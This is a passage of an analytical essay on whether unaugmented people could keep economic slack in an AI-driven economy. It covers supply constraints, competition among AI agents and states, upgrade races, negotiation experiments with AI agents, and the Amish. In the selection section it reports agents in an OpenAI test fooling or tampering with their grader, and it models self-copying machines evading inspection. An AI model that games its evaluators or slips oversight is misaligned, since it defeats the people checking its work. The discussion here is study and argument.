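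Memory chips in 2026 may fit Sen's pattern better than the Bengal famine did, because poorer buyers got less even though output grew. For food, fuel crops are a closer parallel. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) cites their role in recent famines to argue that a small income could become almost useless if another sector grew enormously while food stayed scarce.

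The sharecroppers' experience also suggests protecting slack with claims on a quantity of food or power, which keep their value when prices triple, unlike a fixed sum of money. But the comparison with Bengal is limited, because Bengal's labourers had no say over a colonial government at war and needed rice within weeks. An economy that had years of warning could grow more food.

### How quickly can supply grow?

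The main reason to doubt that AI buyers could permanently price people out is that high prices encourage producers to expand. If firms can make more of something at a steady cost, extra demand raises its price only until new factories open. After that, people can buy it for what it costs to make, however rich the other customers are. How well this protects people depends on how much of what they buy can be produced this way.

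| Part of the basket | How producers can expand | How long a shortage might last |
|---|---|---|
| Phones and computers | New chip factories | Two to three years |
| Food | More planting, better yields | One or a few harvests |
| Electricity | New power plants | One year to many, depending on the region |
| Grid connections | New lines and substations | Several years or longer |
| Housing | Building, where planning rules allow it | Years to decades |
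| Location | No way to expand | Permanent |

Even the supply of chips grows slowly. IDC expects no relief from the shortage before the second half of 2028, and expects the new factories to serve AI customers first because they pay more. It forecasts that PC prices will fall by 2.3% in 2028 but stay above their 2025 level. The argument that supply will grow also assumes that production catches up with demand. If AI firms keep ordering more chips each year than the new factories can make, the shortage could last as long as the boom.

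Electricity supply has responded quickly in some places and barely at all in others. On the grid that serves much of the Midwest, power companies offered 3.4% more capacity in the auction for 2026/27, mostly from new solar farms, and the annual price fell from over $210 per megawatt-day to between $116 and $126, according to Shipley Energy's *How data center demand is reshaping electricity costs across the US*. In PJM, the grid that includes New Jersey, the price has hit its legal cap in three auctions running, and the latest still fell 6,831 megawatts short of what the grid needs for reliability. In *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026) blame constraints outside the market that keep new plants from coming online fast enough.

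Getting power to the right place can be harder than generating it. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) simulated the Texas grid with the announced data centres running. Half a gigawatt of new demand at Childress, in the north of the state, left 496 gigawatt-hours unserved over a summer if nobody built anything new. Ten times as much demand at Houston left only about 35 gigawatt-hours unserved.

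Building power lines along with power plants cut the yearly investment needed to serve all the data centres from $16.7 billion to $4.5 billion. Even then, household power would cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour in the peak season, about 9% of the average US price, with a range of 1.28 to 2.26 cents across different weather years. Allowing new gas plants beside the data centres brought the increase down to 0.92 cents. These results come from one model of one state, but they suggest that permits and planning can matter to households as much as the size of the AI boom.

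In rich countries, land accounts for only a small part of the price of food. American farmers receive roughly 16 cents of each dollar that consumers spend on food. If a fifth of that pays for land, land is about 3% of the price, and a tenfold rise in farm rents would raise food prices by a little under 30%. Cheaper processing and delivery could offset much of that increase. Families in poor countries who buy grain almost straight from the farm would have far less protection from higher rents.

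Builders can add homes, and robots might make construction very cheap, but nobody can add land within a short walk of a particular school or hospital. Machines may have little use for those places. A data centre needs power and a grid connection, and its owner gains nothing from a sea view. Well-paid people who wanted to live near their jobs did much to push up land prices in Silicon Valley, though Korinek named those prices as an early sign of machine demand. The most likely rivals for an unaugmented family's home are other people, such as those who own shares in AI companies or have augmented themselves. More chips and power would make these people richer, so they could bid more for homes on the same streets.

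## Would competition among AI agents, firms and states use up the margin?

Governments could shield people from rising rents and power prices, and companies could keep staff they no longer need, but only while they have system slack, meaning they can spend on people without losing to rivals. Some writers expect AI agents to compete so hard that this slack disappears. Others expect competition to produce cooperation, as it did among people.

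### Why spending on people might disappear

The pessimistic argument starts from the fact that an AI agent can copy itself as soon as it has a computer to run the copy on. A population of agents could therefore grow as fast as it can pay for hardware and power. If some agents spend part of their earnings on people while others spend everything on more copies, the second group grows faster and the first becomes a shrinking share of the whole. This does little harm while the economy is expanding, because a shrinking share of a growing total can still grow. But once the supply of energy or land stops growing, one group can expand only if the other contracts. The agents that spend on people then lose energy and land to the others until they have nothing left to spend.

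Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* gives a well-known version of this argument. Moloch stands for any competition in which everyone gives up something they value because those who keep it lose. In a December 2025 keynote, the AI researcher Beren Millidge summarised Alexander's fear about AI as the fear that agents that multiply quickly will end up living at bare subsistence and lose whatever values their makers gave them, because acting on those values uses resources.

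*Can goodness compete?*, a July 2025 talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, argues that the essay does not properly separate two problems. One is the arms race, in which both sides would rather own fewer weapons. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about such cases because everyone would gain from an agreement. The harder problem is a rival that likes the outcome. He imagines "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, and an agreement to stop would offer them nothing.

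The usual reply is that agents with good values can copy a ruthless rival's methods and then use the gains differently. The AI researcher Paul Christiano called this the strategy-stealing assumption. Carlsmith thinks it may well be false. Good agents may refuse to lie, steal or use methods that cause suffering, and they may have to protect frail humans when their rivals do not. Agents that value power for its own sake can also emerge without anyone building them on purpose. A slight tendency to value power this way may give an agent a small advantage, and selection can then favour a stronger tendency.

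Carlsmith does not claim that such a world would be worthless, since its inhabitants would have to be extremely intelligent and some might be conscious. He still concludes that the best futures would require limits on competition, though the amount of control this might take frightens him.

### Machines that build copies of themselves

Market prices might seem to prevent this, since customers pay for goods, not for a machine's descendants. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) tests that idea with a model.

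Firms in the model use machines and electricity to produce consumer goods and new machines. The supply of electricity is fixed, and firms have to replace every machine after each round of production. Software decides how to split the output. It first builds a set number of new machines, installs its own code in each, and then makes consumer goods with whatever capacity is left. People own all the firms and all the electricity. They also control the electricity and can unplug any machine.

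An ideal machine builds exactly one replacement. If it can produce four units a round, that leaves three units of goods for people. A copying error could create a machine that builds slightly more than one replacement. Whether such machines spread depends on what buyers can find out about them.

If buyers can see exactly how each machine behaves, the price of the faulty type can drop to zero, so firms earn nothing from extra copies and do not give it enough electricity to spread. If buyers cannot tell machines apart, the faulty type gets as much electricity as the others and outgrows them. Ely and Szentes prove that the only stable outcome is then one in which machines build nothing but machines. People own everything but consume nothing, because the price of electricity has fallen to zero.

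Ely and Szentes prove that imperfect inspection is not enough, however precise it is, because small deviations are so hard to catch. For example, suppose an inspector counts each machine's copies with an error of up to 0.1 either way, and small errors are more likely than large ones. Normal machines then get readings between 0.9 and 1.1, so only a reading above 1.1 exposes a greedy machine. Suppose also that buyers destroy every copy an exposed machine makes.

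| Copies built per round | Chance of exposure | Average number of copies that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 1.03 | 4.5% | 0.984 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.919 |

The machines that build even more copies die out, but the one that builds 1% too many doubles its numbers about every 140 rounds. More precise inspection doesn't prevent successful deviations, but it makes them smaller and much slower to spread. If the error is ten times smaller, the fastest-growing deviation in this example takes about 14,000 rounds to double. If a round lasts a year, good inspection could protect people for longer than any government has lasted. The proof shows which outcomes are stable, but not how long an economy would take to move from one to another.

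The model also assumes that a machine copies its own code, which its owner cannot change. Today developers copy AI models and can check that the copies are identical, so random errors should not spread as they do in DNA. The closer parallel is AI systems that help to train their successors, where a small bias towards their own kind could be much harder to spot. Inspection may also get worse as AI improves, because the systems can interfere with it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a test at OpenAI involving roughly 1,200 agents, in which much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

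### When people choose which systems survive

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, object that evolution comes in degrees. Farmers bred cows for milk and sheep for wool, and neither animal became better at resisting farmers. Similarly, selection need not favour selfish AI systems if customers and developers decide which ones spread. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI would be dangerous if it reproduced without supervision. Boudry defended this position again in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026).

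Lo and Zhao work out when human choices are enough to keep AI helpful. They model families of AI systems, each made up of many copies of the same software. A copy can use all its resources to multiply, or it can spend a fraction *c* of them on a service to people. In each cycle of training and deployment, a failure hits the whole family at once with probability *p*, and people then decide which copies to restore. If people favour the copies that helped them, a family that does some helping grows more slowly in normal times but loses less in a failure, so it can outgrow a completely selfish family in the long run.

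If people always identify the helpful copies, and no copy can recover without them, the fastest-growing family has a share *p* ÷ *c* of its copies helping. With a 2% chance of failure (*p*) and a service that takes 10% of a copy's resources (*c*), 20% of copies help. The family then uses 20% × 10%, or 2%, of its resources on people. By the same formula, this share can never exceed the chance of failure, however little the service takes. Alexander made a similar point about rare disasters on Slate Star Codex. In his example, animals lose a shield that requires only 1% more food, because the solar flare it protects against comes once in an eon.

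The insurance also fails easily. With the same numbers, selection favours giving no help if people judge a copy correctly less than about 86% of the time. Even with perfect judgement, help disappears once the family can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can. Checking which systems helped takes effort, and since everyone benefits whoever does it, people may leave it to others.

Paying for help works much better. If people reward helpful copies in ordinary times, and the extra reward makes up for what those copies lose by helping, selection favours a family in which every copy helps. With 90% accuracy, the reward would have to be an eighth of what a copy normally earns for its own growth. Paying customers already do something close to this, so AI firms could keep serving people for as long as people can pay. Carlsmith pointed out in *Consciousness and Competition*, a 2025 interview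 on the ForeCast podcast, that markets respond to people's preferences in proportion to their wealth.

### Could competition make AI kinder?

Millidge argues that harsh competition does not destroy everything people value, because it produced human beings, including their friendships, their anger at cheats and their ideas of justice. Groups whose members helped one another outcompeted others, and much of morality consists of ways to keep such help going. Millidge thinks slack mostly produces drift. A species without pressure changes at random, and since most random changes are for the worse, it tends to end up strange and not particularly good.

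Competition also need not end with a single winner. Many kinds of plankton coexist in much the same water despite severe competition. When one kind becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, which limits how far it can spread. Millidge expects something similar among AI systems. If most were reasonably well behaved, they would have strong reasons to unite against one that tried to take everything.

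AI systems might find cooperation easier than people do. Hadfield and Koh (2025) note in *An Economy of AI Agents* that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate in situations where two strangers would each do better by cheating. Pricing programs have also learned to keep prices above the competitive level, in experiments and in real markets. So AI firms may have wider margins than the selection argument assumes. But high prices move money from customers to the firms' owners, who need not spend any of it on people.

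Cheaper coordination could also reduce the number of firms. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which, as organisational costs fall, the economy shifts abruptly from many specialised firms to a few very large ones. With fewer rivals, those firms could afford to be more generous, but they would have less reason to fear losing customers or staff if they were not.

By Millidge's own account, cooperation evolves only when the parties have roughly equal power, both gain from dealing with each other, and they meet again and remember how the other behaved. Unaugmented people could fail to meet the first two conditions if AI systems become much more capable and no longer need their work. Commenters on the keynote made this objection, and one pointed to how humans have treated other animals. Millidge agreed that the cooperation might not include humans. As a remedy, Millidge suggests connecting human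 brains directly to AI systems, which would not help people who refuse to be augmented.

In the ForeCast interview, Carlsmith responds to the claim that competition made us by imagining a small fish that creates a middle-sized fish. The middle-sized fish could in turn create a big fish that would eat it. It can be glad that the process produced it and still want the process to stop there.

Alexander's argument for slack is more moderate than the one Millidge criticises. On Slate Star Codex he argues that his eyeless animals would also fail to evolve eyes if there were no competition, since the few that happened to acquire them would gain no advantage. In his account, moderate competition works best, but if one animal competed less on its own, the others would displace it. Slack has to come from a larger unit that sets rules for its members and competes with other units. A body, for example,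 stops its cells from multiplying freely, and a university gives its researchers tenure.

A state could similarly limit competition among its firms and make them all contribute to people's support. But supporting people whose work it no longer needed would give the state no advantage over other states, and would have a cost that can be estimated.

### Two economies, 50 years apart

Suppose two states start out equal, and each would grow by 30% a year if it reinvested all its output. That is many times faster than any rich country grows today, but forecasts of full automation often include growth of this kind. Suppose also that growth falls in proportion to the share of output a state spends on people, so that spending 20% reduces growth by a fifth, to 24%. The table shows how far behind a state that spends on people would be after 50 years if the other spent nothing.

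| Share of output spent on people | Yearly growth | Economy after 50 years (start = 1) | The rival is larger by a factor of | Yearly spending on people after 50 years (starting economy = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 498,000 | 1 | 0 |
| 2% | 29.4% | 395,000 | 1.26 | 7,900 |
| 10% | 27% | 155,000 | 3.2 | 15,500 |
| 20% | 24% | 46,900 | 10.6 | 9,400 |

The state that spends 2% will reach its rival's present size in about 11 months, and the state that spends 20% will take 11 years. The higher share does not help people forever either. After 54 years the state that spends 2% spends more on its people each year than the state that spends 20%, because its economy has grown so much larger.

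The damage comes from spending a constant share of a fast-growing economy. If a state instead spends a fixed sum on people each year, equal to 20% of its first year's output, its growth starts at 24% but soon approaches 30%, and its rival's economy never becomes more than 1.25 times as large. A state could therefore easily afford a floor that pays for a fixed basket of goods, even when competing with a rival that spends nothing. But if land or energy makes up much of the basket and its price rises as fast as the economy grows, the cost becomes a constant share of output again and the gap keeps widening.

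The example probably overstates how far the state would fall behind, because some spending on people, such as education, would make the economy more productive for as long as people's work mattered. At today's growth rates of around 2% a year, rather than the 30% in the example, a state that spent 20% on people would fall behind by a factor of only 1.2 in 50 years.

### When falling behind matters

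A state that nobody threatens can fall behind without much harm. Even the one that spends 20% is about 47,000 times richer than when it started. But it would have less than 9% of the two states' combined income, so its rival could outbid it for almost any scarce import, such as energy or minerals. The state that spends 2% would have 44% and could still compete. Either state would be safer if it had its own supply of these resources and did not sell it.

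Firms have much less room than states to spend money on supporting people. Customers can switch suppliers in a moment, so a firm whose prices are 2% higher can lose most of its sales within a year, long before slow growth would have hurt it. Hadfield and Koh expect AI agents to check prices for their users, which would speed up such losses unless the sellers' agents colluded. A firm that supports people therefore needs rules that impose the same cost on its competitors, customers who will pay extra, or a product that others cannot copy.

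Relative economic size matters most in war. Military planners have a rule of thumb that an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength. If military strength were proportional to the size of the economy, the state that spends 20% would become vulnerable to its rival after 23 years, and the state that spends 2% after about 237. Both dates depend on the three-to-one ratio. If defence became much easier than attack, as nuclear weapons have arguably made it for some small states, a state might be safe even from a rival 10.6 times its size. If AI made surprise attacks easy, a rival only 1.26 times its size might be a threat.

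People disagree about whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage, at least in space, where the longest races would take place. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought it about 80% likely that defenders would, and concluded that unrestrained competition with locusts would lose only about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith often meets people who are confident that defenders would have the advantage, but he does not share their confidence. Even if they are right, a state can defend only the territory it already holds. If it spent so much on its people that it expanded slowly, it could keep all of that territory while its rivals claimed the rest.

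## How hard would it be to stay unaugmented?

A person who declines to upgrade can fall behind a neighbour who accepts, much as a state that spends heavily on its people can fall behind a rival. In 2026 declining is hardly a disadvantage, because no upgrade on the market makes a healthy adult much more capable. The closest thing is an AI agent that acts for its user, and in some experiments people with weaker agents already get worse deals.

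### What people can buy in 2026

Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, has worked with a little over 30 participants, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). In November the US Food and Drug Administration allowed it to start a pivotal trial, the late-stage kind meant to support an application for approval. The patients have ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. The implant has no price because Neuralink cannot yet sell it, and even a successful trial would not automatically allow sales, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (2026).

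Neuralink's implant records activity in the part of the brain that moves the hands and arms, and software turns it into commands for a computer. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which summarises the company's own figures, reports that several users reached 8 to 10 bits per second, the range an able-bodied person manages with a mouse, and that some typed up to 40 words a minute. That is a large gain for someone who is paralysed, but brain surgery would leave a person with working hands about as fast as before.

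Merge Labs wants to go further and connect people to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded the company, which has raised $252 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup*. It too plans to start with medical products and turn to the general public later (The Nightly's *Sam Altman’s Merge raises $367m to link brains and computers* gives the sum in Australian dollars).

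Parents who conceive by IVF can already pay a company to score each embryo's DNA before they choose one. IVF often costs $15,000 to $20,000 a cycle in the United States, and Nucleus Genomics charged about $6,000 for the scoring in 2025. Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the top-scoring embryo would add about 2.5 IQ points on average, with wide uncertainty for any one child. The Guardian reported in 2024 that the start-up Heliospect Genomics was promising more than six points and charging up to $50,000 to test 100 embryos. Whatever the true gain, a child conceived in 2026 will not be looking for work until the 2040s.

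Drugs work quickly, but their effects are small. In 2020, Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled the trials on healthy adults and found that a dose of modafinil, a drug for sleep disorders, improved test performance by 0.12 standard deviations. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, improved it by 0.21. On an IQ scale, those gains would be two or three points.

| | Price | Gain for a healthy adult |
|---|---|---|
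| Brain implant | Not for sale | None shown |
| Embryo selection | Thousands of dollars, plus IVF | None; a few IQ points for the child |
| Stimulant drugs | About a dollar a tablet for generic modafinil | Small, and gone within a day |
| AI agent | Free to $200 a month or more | Large for some tasks |

Using an AI agent does not count as augmentation, but it can give a person an advantage over someone who doesn't use one. It is also the only item in the table that could spread to most of the population within a few years.

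### If the rich upgrade first

Human intelligence varies little compared with the gap between people and the next-closest species. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that if money could buy powerful upgrades to intelligence, the richest people could become orders of magnitude more productive than everyone else. The richest would also have a strong reason to keep buying upgrades, because other rich people might otherwise overtake them.

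Everyone else would have to rely on technology that had entered the public domain. How far behind they would be depends on the pace of progress. If the best upgrade improves by 10% a year and each version becomes cheap when its 20-year patent expires, the elite stays 6.7 times ahead. At 30% a year, the elite stays 190 times ahead, and halving the patent term would cut that to 14.

In this example the ratio stays the same because progress is steady. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made the general point on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024 that if AI systems all grow exponentially, their relative power doesn't change, but if growth itself speeds up, whoever is slightly ahead pulls further away.

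Korinek and Stiglitz compare human upgrades with healthcare, which some countries treat as a right and others provide largely to those who can pay. In the United States, the life spans of rich and poor have diverged in recent decades, partly because only some people can afford expensive new treatments. Countries might differ just as much over access to upgrades. If only the rich had access, Korinek and Stiglitz expect that upgraded people would in effect become a separate species. The historian Yuval Harari calls the two resulting classes "the gods" and "the useless".

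The second class could shrink without anyone starving. Korinek and Stiglitz write that this would happen if more and more people had fewer children because they decided they could not afford the space, education and prospects they wanted for them.

Altman thinks people should merge with AI. In a 2017 passage that Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* quotes, he guessed that humans would either work out how to merge successfully or fade away after serving as a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. The essay, from early 2024, agrees that augmenting our brains is probably the only way to keep up, but expects wearable devices to provide much of that augmentation. Buterin has also suggested merging, though podcast host Rob Wiblin suspected that this was a vain hope.

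Much depends on whether the person in a human-AI pair would contribute anything. An AI system connected to a person has to wait for them, unlike a rival system working alone. *Humanity's Next Leap* suggests that people could contribute tacit knowledge, which they use but can't write down, and that brain data might let AI draw on it. But an AI that had learned this knowledge might no longer need the person it came from. Merging could then keep people competitive for a while, as comparative advantage does, but this might not last.

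*Humanity's Next Leap* is enthusiastic about merging and sceptical of regulation almost throughout. Yet it predicts that people who merge will outcompete the rest, "perhaps comically so", and concludes that governments will probably have to protect those who opt out.

### The upgrade race as a game

People might upgrade even if they would all prefer that nobody did. Suppose Anna and another person compete for the same job, home or contract. An upgrade costs 3. If only one of them upgrades, that person gains 5 at the other's expense. If both do, neither has an advantage and each has spent 3. The table shows Anna's results.

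| | Rival declines | Rival upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Anna declines | 0 | −5 |
| Anna upgrades | 5 − 3 = 2 | −3 |

Anna is better off upgrading whatever her rival does. She gets 2 instead of 0 if the rival doesn't upgrade, and −3 instead of −5 if the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both upgrade and end up at −3, although both would have had 0 if neither had upgraded.

Now suppose a floor limits the loser's loss to 2. If the rival upgrades, Anna does better by declining, because losing 2 is better than losing 3. She would still prefer to be the only one who upgrades, so the likely result is that one of them upgrades and the other relies on the floor. If they have to decide without knowing what the other will do, each upgrades with a probability of two-thirds.

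The floor works here because it keeps what a person loses by not upgrading below the cost of upgrading. That gets harder as upgrades get cheaper. If the cost fell from 3 to 1, a floor that limits the loss to 2 would no longer be enough, and both would upgrade again. So a fixed floor might prevent the race while implants cost as much as a house but not once they cost as much as a phone.

If a government made the upgrade free, both people would take it and end up at 0, the same as if neither had. This would help someone who couldn't afford the upgrade, but someone who refuses it on principle would face only upgraded rivals and, without a floor, could expect to lose 5 each time.

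Who pays for the floor also matters. The floor gives the loser 3, and if the winner pays it, the winner's result falls from 2 to −1. Upgrading alone is then a mistake, so neither person upgrades and nobody needs the floor.

That outcome depends on the upgrade being a pure contest, in which one person's gain is another's loss. Suppose it also raises each user's output by 4. If both people upgrade, each ends up at 1 instead of 0, so discouraging them would make society worse off. A lone upgrader would make 6 and could pay the other person's 3 and have 3 left. The philosopher Allen Buchanan argued in *Beyond Humanity?* (2011) that many enhancements would be productive in this way, as literacy and computers were. If he is right, a floor would mainly make refusal bearable rather than stop the race.

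Real races also have more than two players, and some may not care about the downsides. Sports federations ban performance-enhancing drugs because athletes face the same incentives, and the federations can test every competitor in an event. Employers and governments would find it much harder to test everyone who applies for a job or bids for a house.

### Do people with weaker AI agents get worse deals?

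*Agentic Inequality* (2025) uses its title to mean the advantage some people may gain over others by having AI agents when the others have none, or by having better agents or more of them. Experiments so far have mostly tested differences in agent quality.

The most realistic experiment is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025 the company gave 69 employees $100 each and had AI agents buy and sell their belongings for them, with no human intervention. It ran the market four times. In two runs every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model at the time, and in the other two each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead.

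People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the average price was about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. People rated the deals as equally fair whichever model made them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results.

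Anthropic sells both models and chose its own staff as subjects, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to other markets. But Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found a gap in the same direction with other companies' models. They had agents haggle over real products, including cars, electronics and homes. When facing a strong seller, buyers with a weak agent paid about 2% more than buyers with a strong one. Sellers with a weak agent lost more, taking in 9.5% less on average and 14% less with the weakest model. Weak agents also made costlier mistakes. One small model agreed to a price above its user's budget in nearly 12% of cases, versus under 2% for the strongest negotiator in that comparison.

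These models are now old, and buyers can get better ones cheaply, so the results are better evidence of the gap between good and bad agents than of where today's consumers stand. The gap would have a modest effect on household slack. If the $20,000 decent-life basket cost 2% more, the ratio in the earlier example would fall from 1.5 to 1.47. A 12% increase, roughly the gap weak buyers faced in Anthropic's market, would cut it to 1.34, but only if people haggled over everything they bought. In rich countries, people mostly haggle over homes, cars and pay. They are the sellers when they negotiate pay, and a 9.5% loss on a $60,000 salary would be $5,700 a year.

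Giving an AI agent better instructions may matter more than using a better model. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write negotiating instructions for an AI agent, which then bargained over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could pay $22,000 elsewhere, so each pair was splitting $4,000. Everyone had the same goal and could test their instructions as often as they liked.

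The results varied at least as much as when people haggled in person. Personal characteristics such as gender and personality explained about 17% of the variation, even though the agents had no information about these characteristics, and switching to better models made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the skill of instructing an agent well "machine fluency".

In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. Differences in study design probably explain much of this disagreement. Anthropic's employees gave short interviews before a busy market with hundreds of different items, while the car negotiators wrote detailed strategies for one sale with known limits. Either way, giving everyone the same agent would not guarantee equal results.

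People without an AI agent do not always lose out. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player valued the colours differently, so a good trade could benefit both sides. When players could let an AI act for them, those who traded unaided gained 21.6% more, because the agents proposed better trades than people usually think of. Groups as a whole also appeared to gain, but that result was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Haggling over the price of a car offers no such mutual gains, because every dollar one side saves comes from the other.

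Sending an AI agent to bargain with people can backfire. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 Americans divide 12 points in groups of three, where any two players could make a deal. Every player was human, but the screen labelled some of them as AI. In mixed groups, the players labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round. They got lower opening offers and did worse even when all three players signed the deal. The gap was about the same when the instructions described the AI as acting for a human, though the study could not rule out a modest difference.

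So showing up in person is an advantage as long as the counterpart is human and cares about it, but that advantage would disappear in a market where agents deal with agents. These experiments also don't test what happens when one side has many more agents than the other. A landlord with a thousand agents could check every listing in a city before a tenant opened the first one.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts the early evidence that weaker agents lose, but argues that agents could greatly reduce the power that online platforms now have over their users. A tenant with a mediocre agent may still do better than a tenant with only the landlord's website.

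### The Amish

The Amish have declined much of modern technology for more than a century while living in one of the world's richest economies. They are Christian communities, mostly in Pennsylvania, Ohio and Indiana, who generally do without cars, grid electricity and schooling past the eighth grade. Each church district decides which technologies to allow, and many workshops run modern tools on diesel engines and compressed air.

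The Amish population has been doubling roughly every 20 years. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College estimated it at about 411,000 in 2025, up from about 178,000 in 2000. Families commonly have six or more children, and around 85% or more of those children join the church as adults. In Korinek and Stiglitz's scenario, unenhanced people dwindle because they feel too poor to raise families. The Amish show that a group can fall behind in technology without dwindling.

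Growth has made land the main problem for the Amish, because the supply of land in any one place is fixed. Farmland in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, often sells for more than $20,000 an acre, several times the national average for cropland. At that price a 60-acre farm costs $1.2 million, not counting livestock. Developers push prices up, and so do Amish families bidding against one another for farms near their relatives.

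Many Amish families have moved to cheaper areas and founded new settlements. Others have left farming for work that needs a house and a workshop rather than 60 acres. In Lancaster County, farmers are now a minority of Amish household heads, and most of the others build furniture, sheds and houses or run shops. Their firms fail far less often than other new American businesses, which researchers attribute to low overheads, family labour and a good reputation.

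The upgrade game helps to explain why the Amish can hold out. Everyone in a church district has agreed to decline upgrades, so neighbours do not race one another, and the church may shun a baptised member who breaks the rules. This makes refusal easy for each family, but it is hard on people who leave with an eighth-grade education.

The Amish way of life depends heavily on outsiders, who buy Amish furniture, drive the Amish to distant jobs, make their engines and tools, and run the hospitals they use. In northern Indiana, more than half of Amish household heads worked in factories before the 2008 recession, many of them making recreational vehicles, and layoffs hit the community hard. The Amish pay income and property taxes, but they depend on legal exceptions. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court allowed them to end schooling early, and in 1965 Congress exempted self-employed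 Amish people from Social Security taxes. In return, they give up the benefits and support their own old and sick.

An economy of advanced AI would remove some of these supports. The neighbours of the Amish have computers and tractors, but they are no more intelligent than the Amish and still want to buy hand-built tables. If AI-run workshops made equally good tables for a tenth of the price, the Amish would depend on customers who pay extra for human work, as buyers of art prints did in Imas's experiment. The Amish are also only about 0.1% of the US population, so exempting them from Social Security costs the government very little. Exempting a third of the country would cost a lot. Their example is good evidence that a community with land or customers can decline technology and flourish, but weak evidence about people who have neither.

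### Who gets left out when society changes

People who decline augmentation also face losses unrelated to income. Buchanan described these in a 1996 essay, *Choosing Who Will Be Disabled*, arguing that whether a person counts as disabled depends partly on what society asks of its members. Someone who cannot read has little trouble in a village where nobody reads, but a great deal in an office economy. When a society reorganises itself around a new ability, people who lack it therefore become disabled, even though nothing about them has changed.

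Buchanan compared choosing how an economy runs to a family choosing a card game. If the adults pick bridge, the small children cannot play. If they pick something simple, everyone can play but the adults are bored. Buchanan thinks both sides have a legitimate interest, so the simple game is not always the right choice. People with greater abilities would lose something if the whole economy had to run at the speed of people without those abilities.

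The family could also play two games. A society does this when it builds a fast system and keeps the slow one open. Some laws already require it:

- Norway strengthened the right to pay cash in shops in October 2024, for purchases up to 20,000 kroner.
- New York City has barred most shops from refusing cash since 2020.
- In the United States, a federal law of 2000 generally requires a company to get a consumer's consent before it replaces legally required paper notices with electronic ones.
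- Brussels adopted rules in 2024 that oblige public bodies to keep serving people at a counter, by phone and by post.
- Voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva added a right to an offline life to their constitution in 2023, with 94% in favour.

These laws exist mainly for people who are old, poor or uneasy with computers, but they would help unaugmented people in the same way. In the terms of the game, they reduce the loss from declining. None of them provides an income, which is the role of cash floors, and most protect access without controlling its price. Some American companies charge a few dollars a month for a paper bill. At $3 a month on ten accounts, a person who insisted on paper would pay $360 a year, which would reduce slack from 1.5 to 1.47.

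Keeping the old system open also costs more per person as fewer people use it. Denmark's national postal company, PostNord, delivered its last letter at the end of 2025, after letter volume had fallen by more than 90% in 25 years. Danes can still send letters through a private firm, but most of the red postboxes have gone.

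## What would a good life for everyone cost?

An unaugmented person with no job or property could still live well if someone else paid for the decent-life basket. The most this could cost is the price of covering everyone, which is about $164 trillion a year at $20,000 each for 8.2 billion people.

At market exchange rates, the bill would be 130% of world output in 2026, which the International Monetary Fund's April forecast puts at $126.3 trillion (*Statistical Appendix*, 2026). Market rates overstate the problem because rent, food and haircuts cost less in poor countries. At purchasing power parity, which corrects for such price differences, world output is $222.8 trillion and the bill is 74% of it. Paying it would leave roughly what the world now invests each year, so if that investment continued, nobody would have anything to spend above the basket.

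If the basket's price stayed the same, the bill at market rates would fall to 13% of output in an economy ten times larger and to 1.3% in one a hundred times larger.

| Growth per year | Years until the economy is 10 times larger | Years until it is 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 75 | 151 |
| 10% | 24 | 48 |
| 30% | 9 | 18 |
| 100% | 3.3 | 6.6 |

The first row is the present. In October the IMF forecast growth of 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027 (The Korea Times, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026). The last row is close to what the independent researcher Carl Shulman expects once AI and robots can do all the work. Shulman said that such a transition would more likely than not begin within 20 years, and that the economy might then double within months (Wiblin and Harris, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, 2024). He acknowledged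 that the vast majority of economists gave very low odds even to a speed-up as large as the Industrial Revolution's.

The table also assumes that the basket stays at $20,000. If a fifth of it were spent on resources in fixed supply whose price rose as fast as the economy, the bill would never drop below 26% of output, however rich the world became. In that case, money is a poor guide to what people could have, so it helps to count the energy and land directly.

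### Energy

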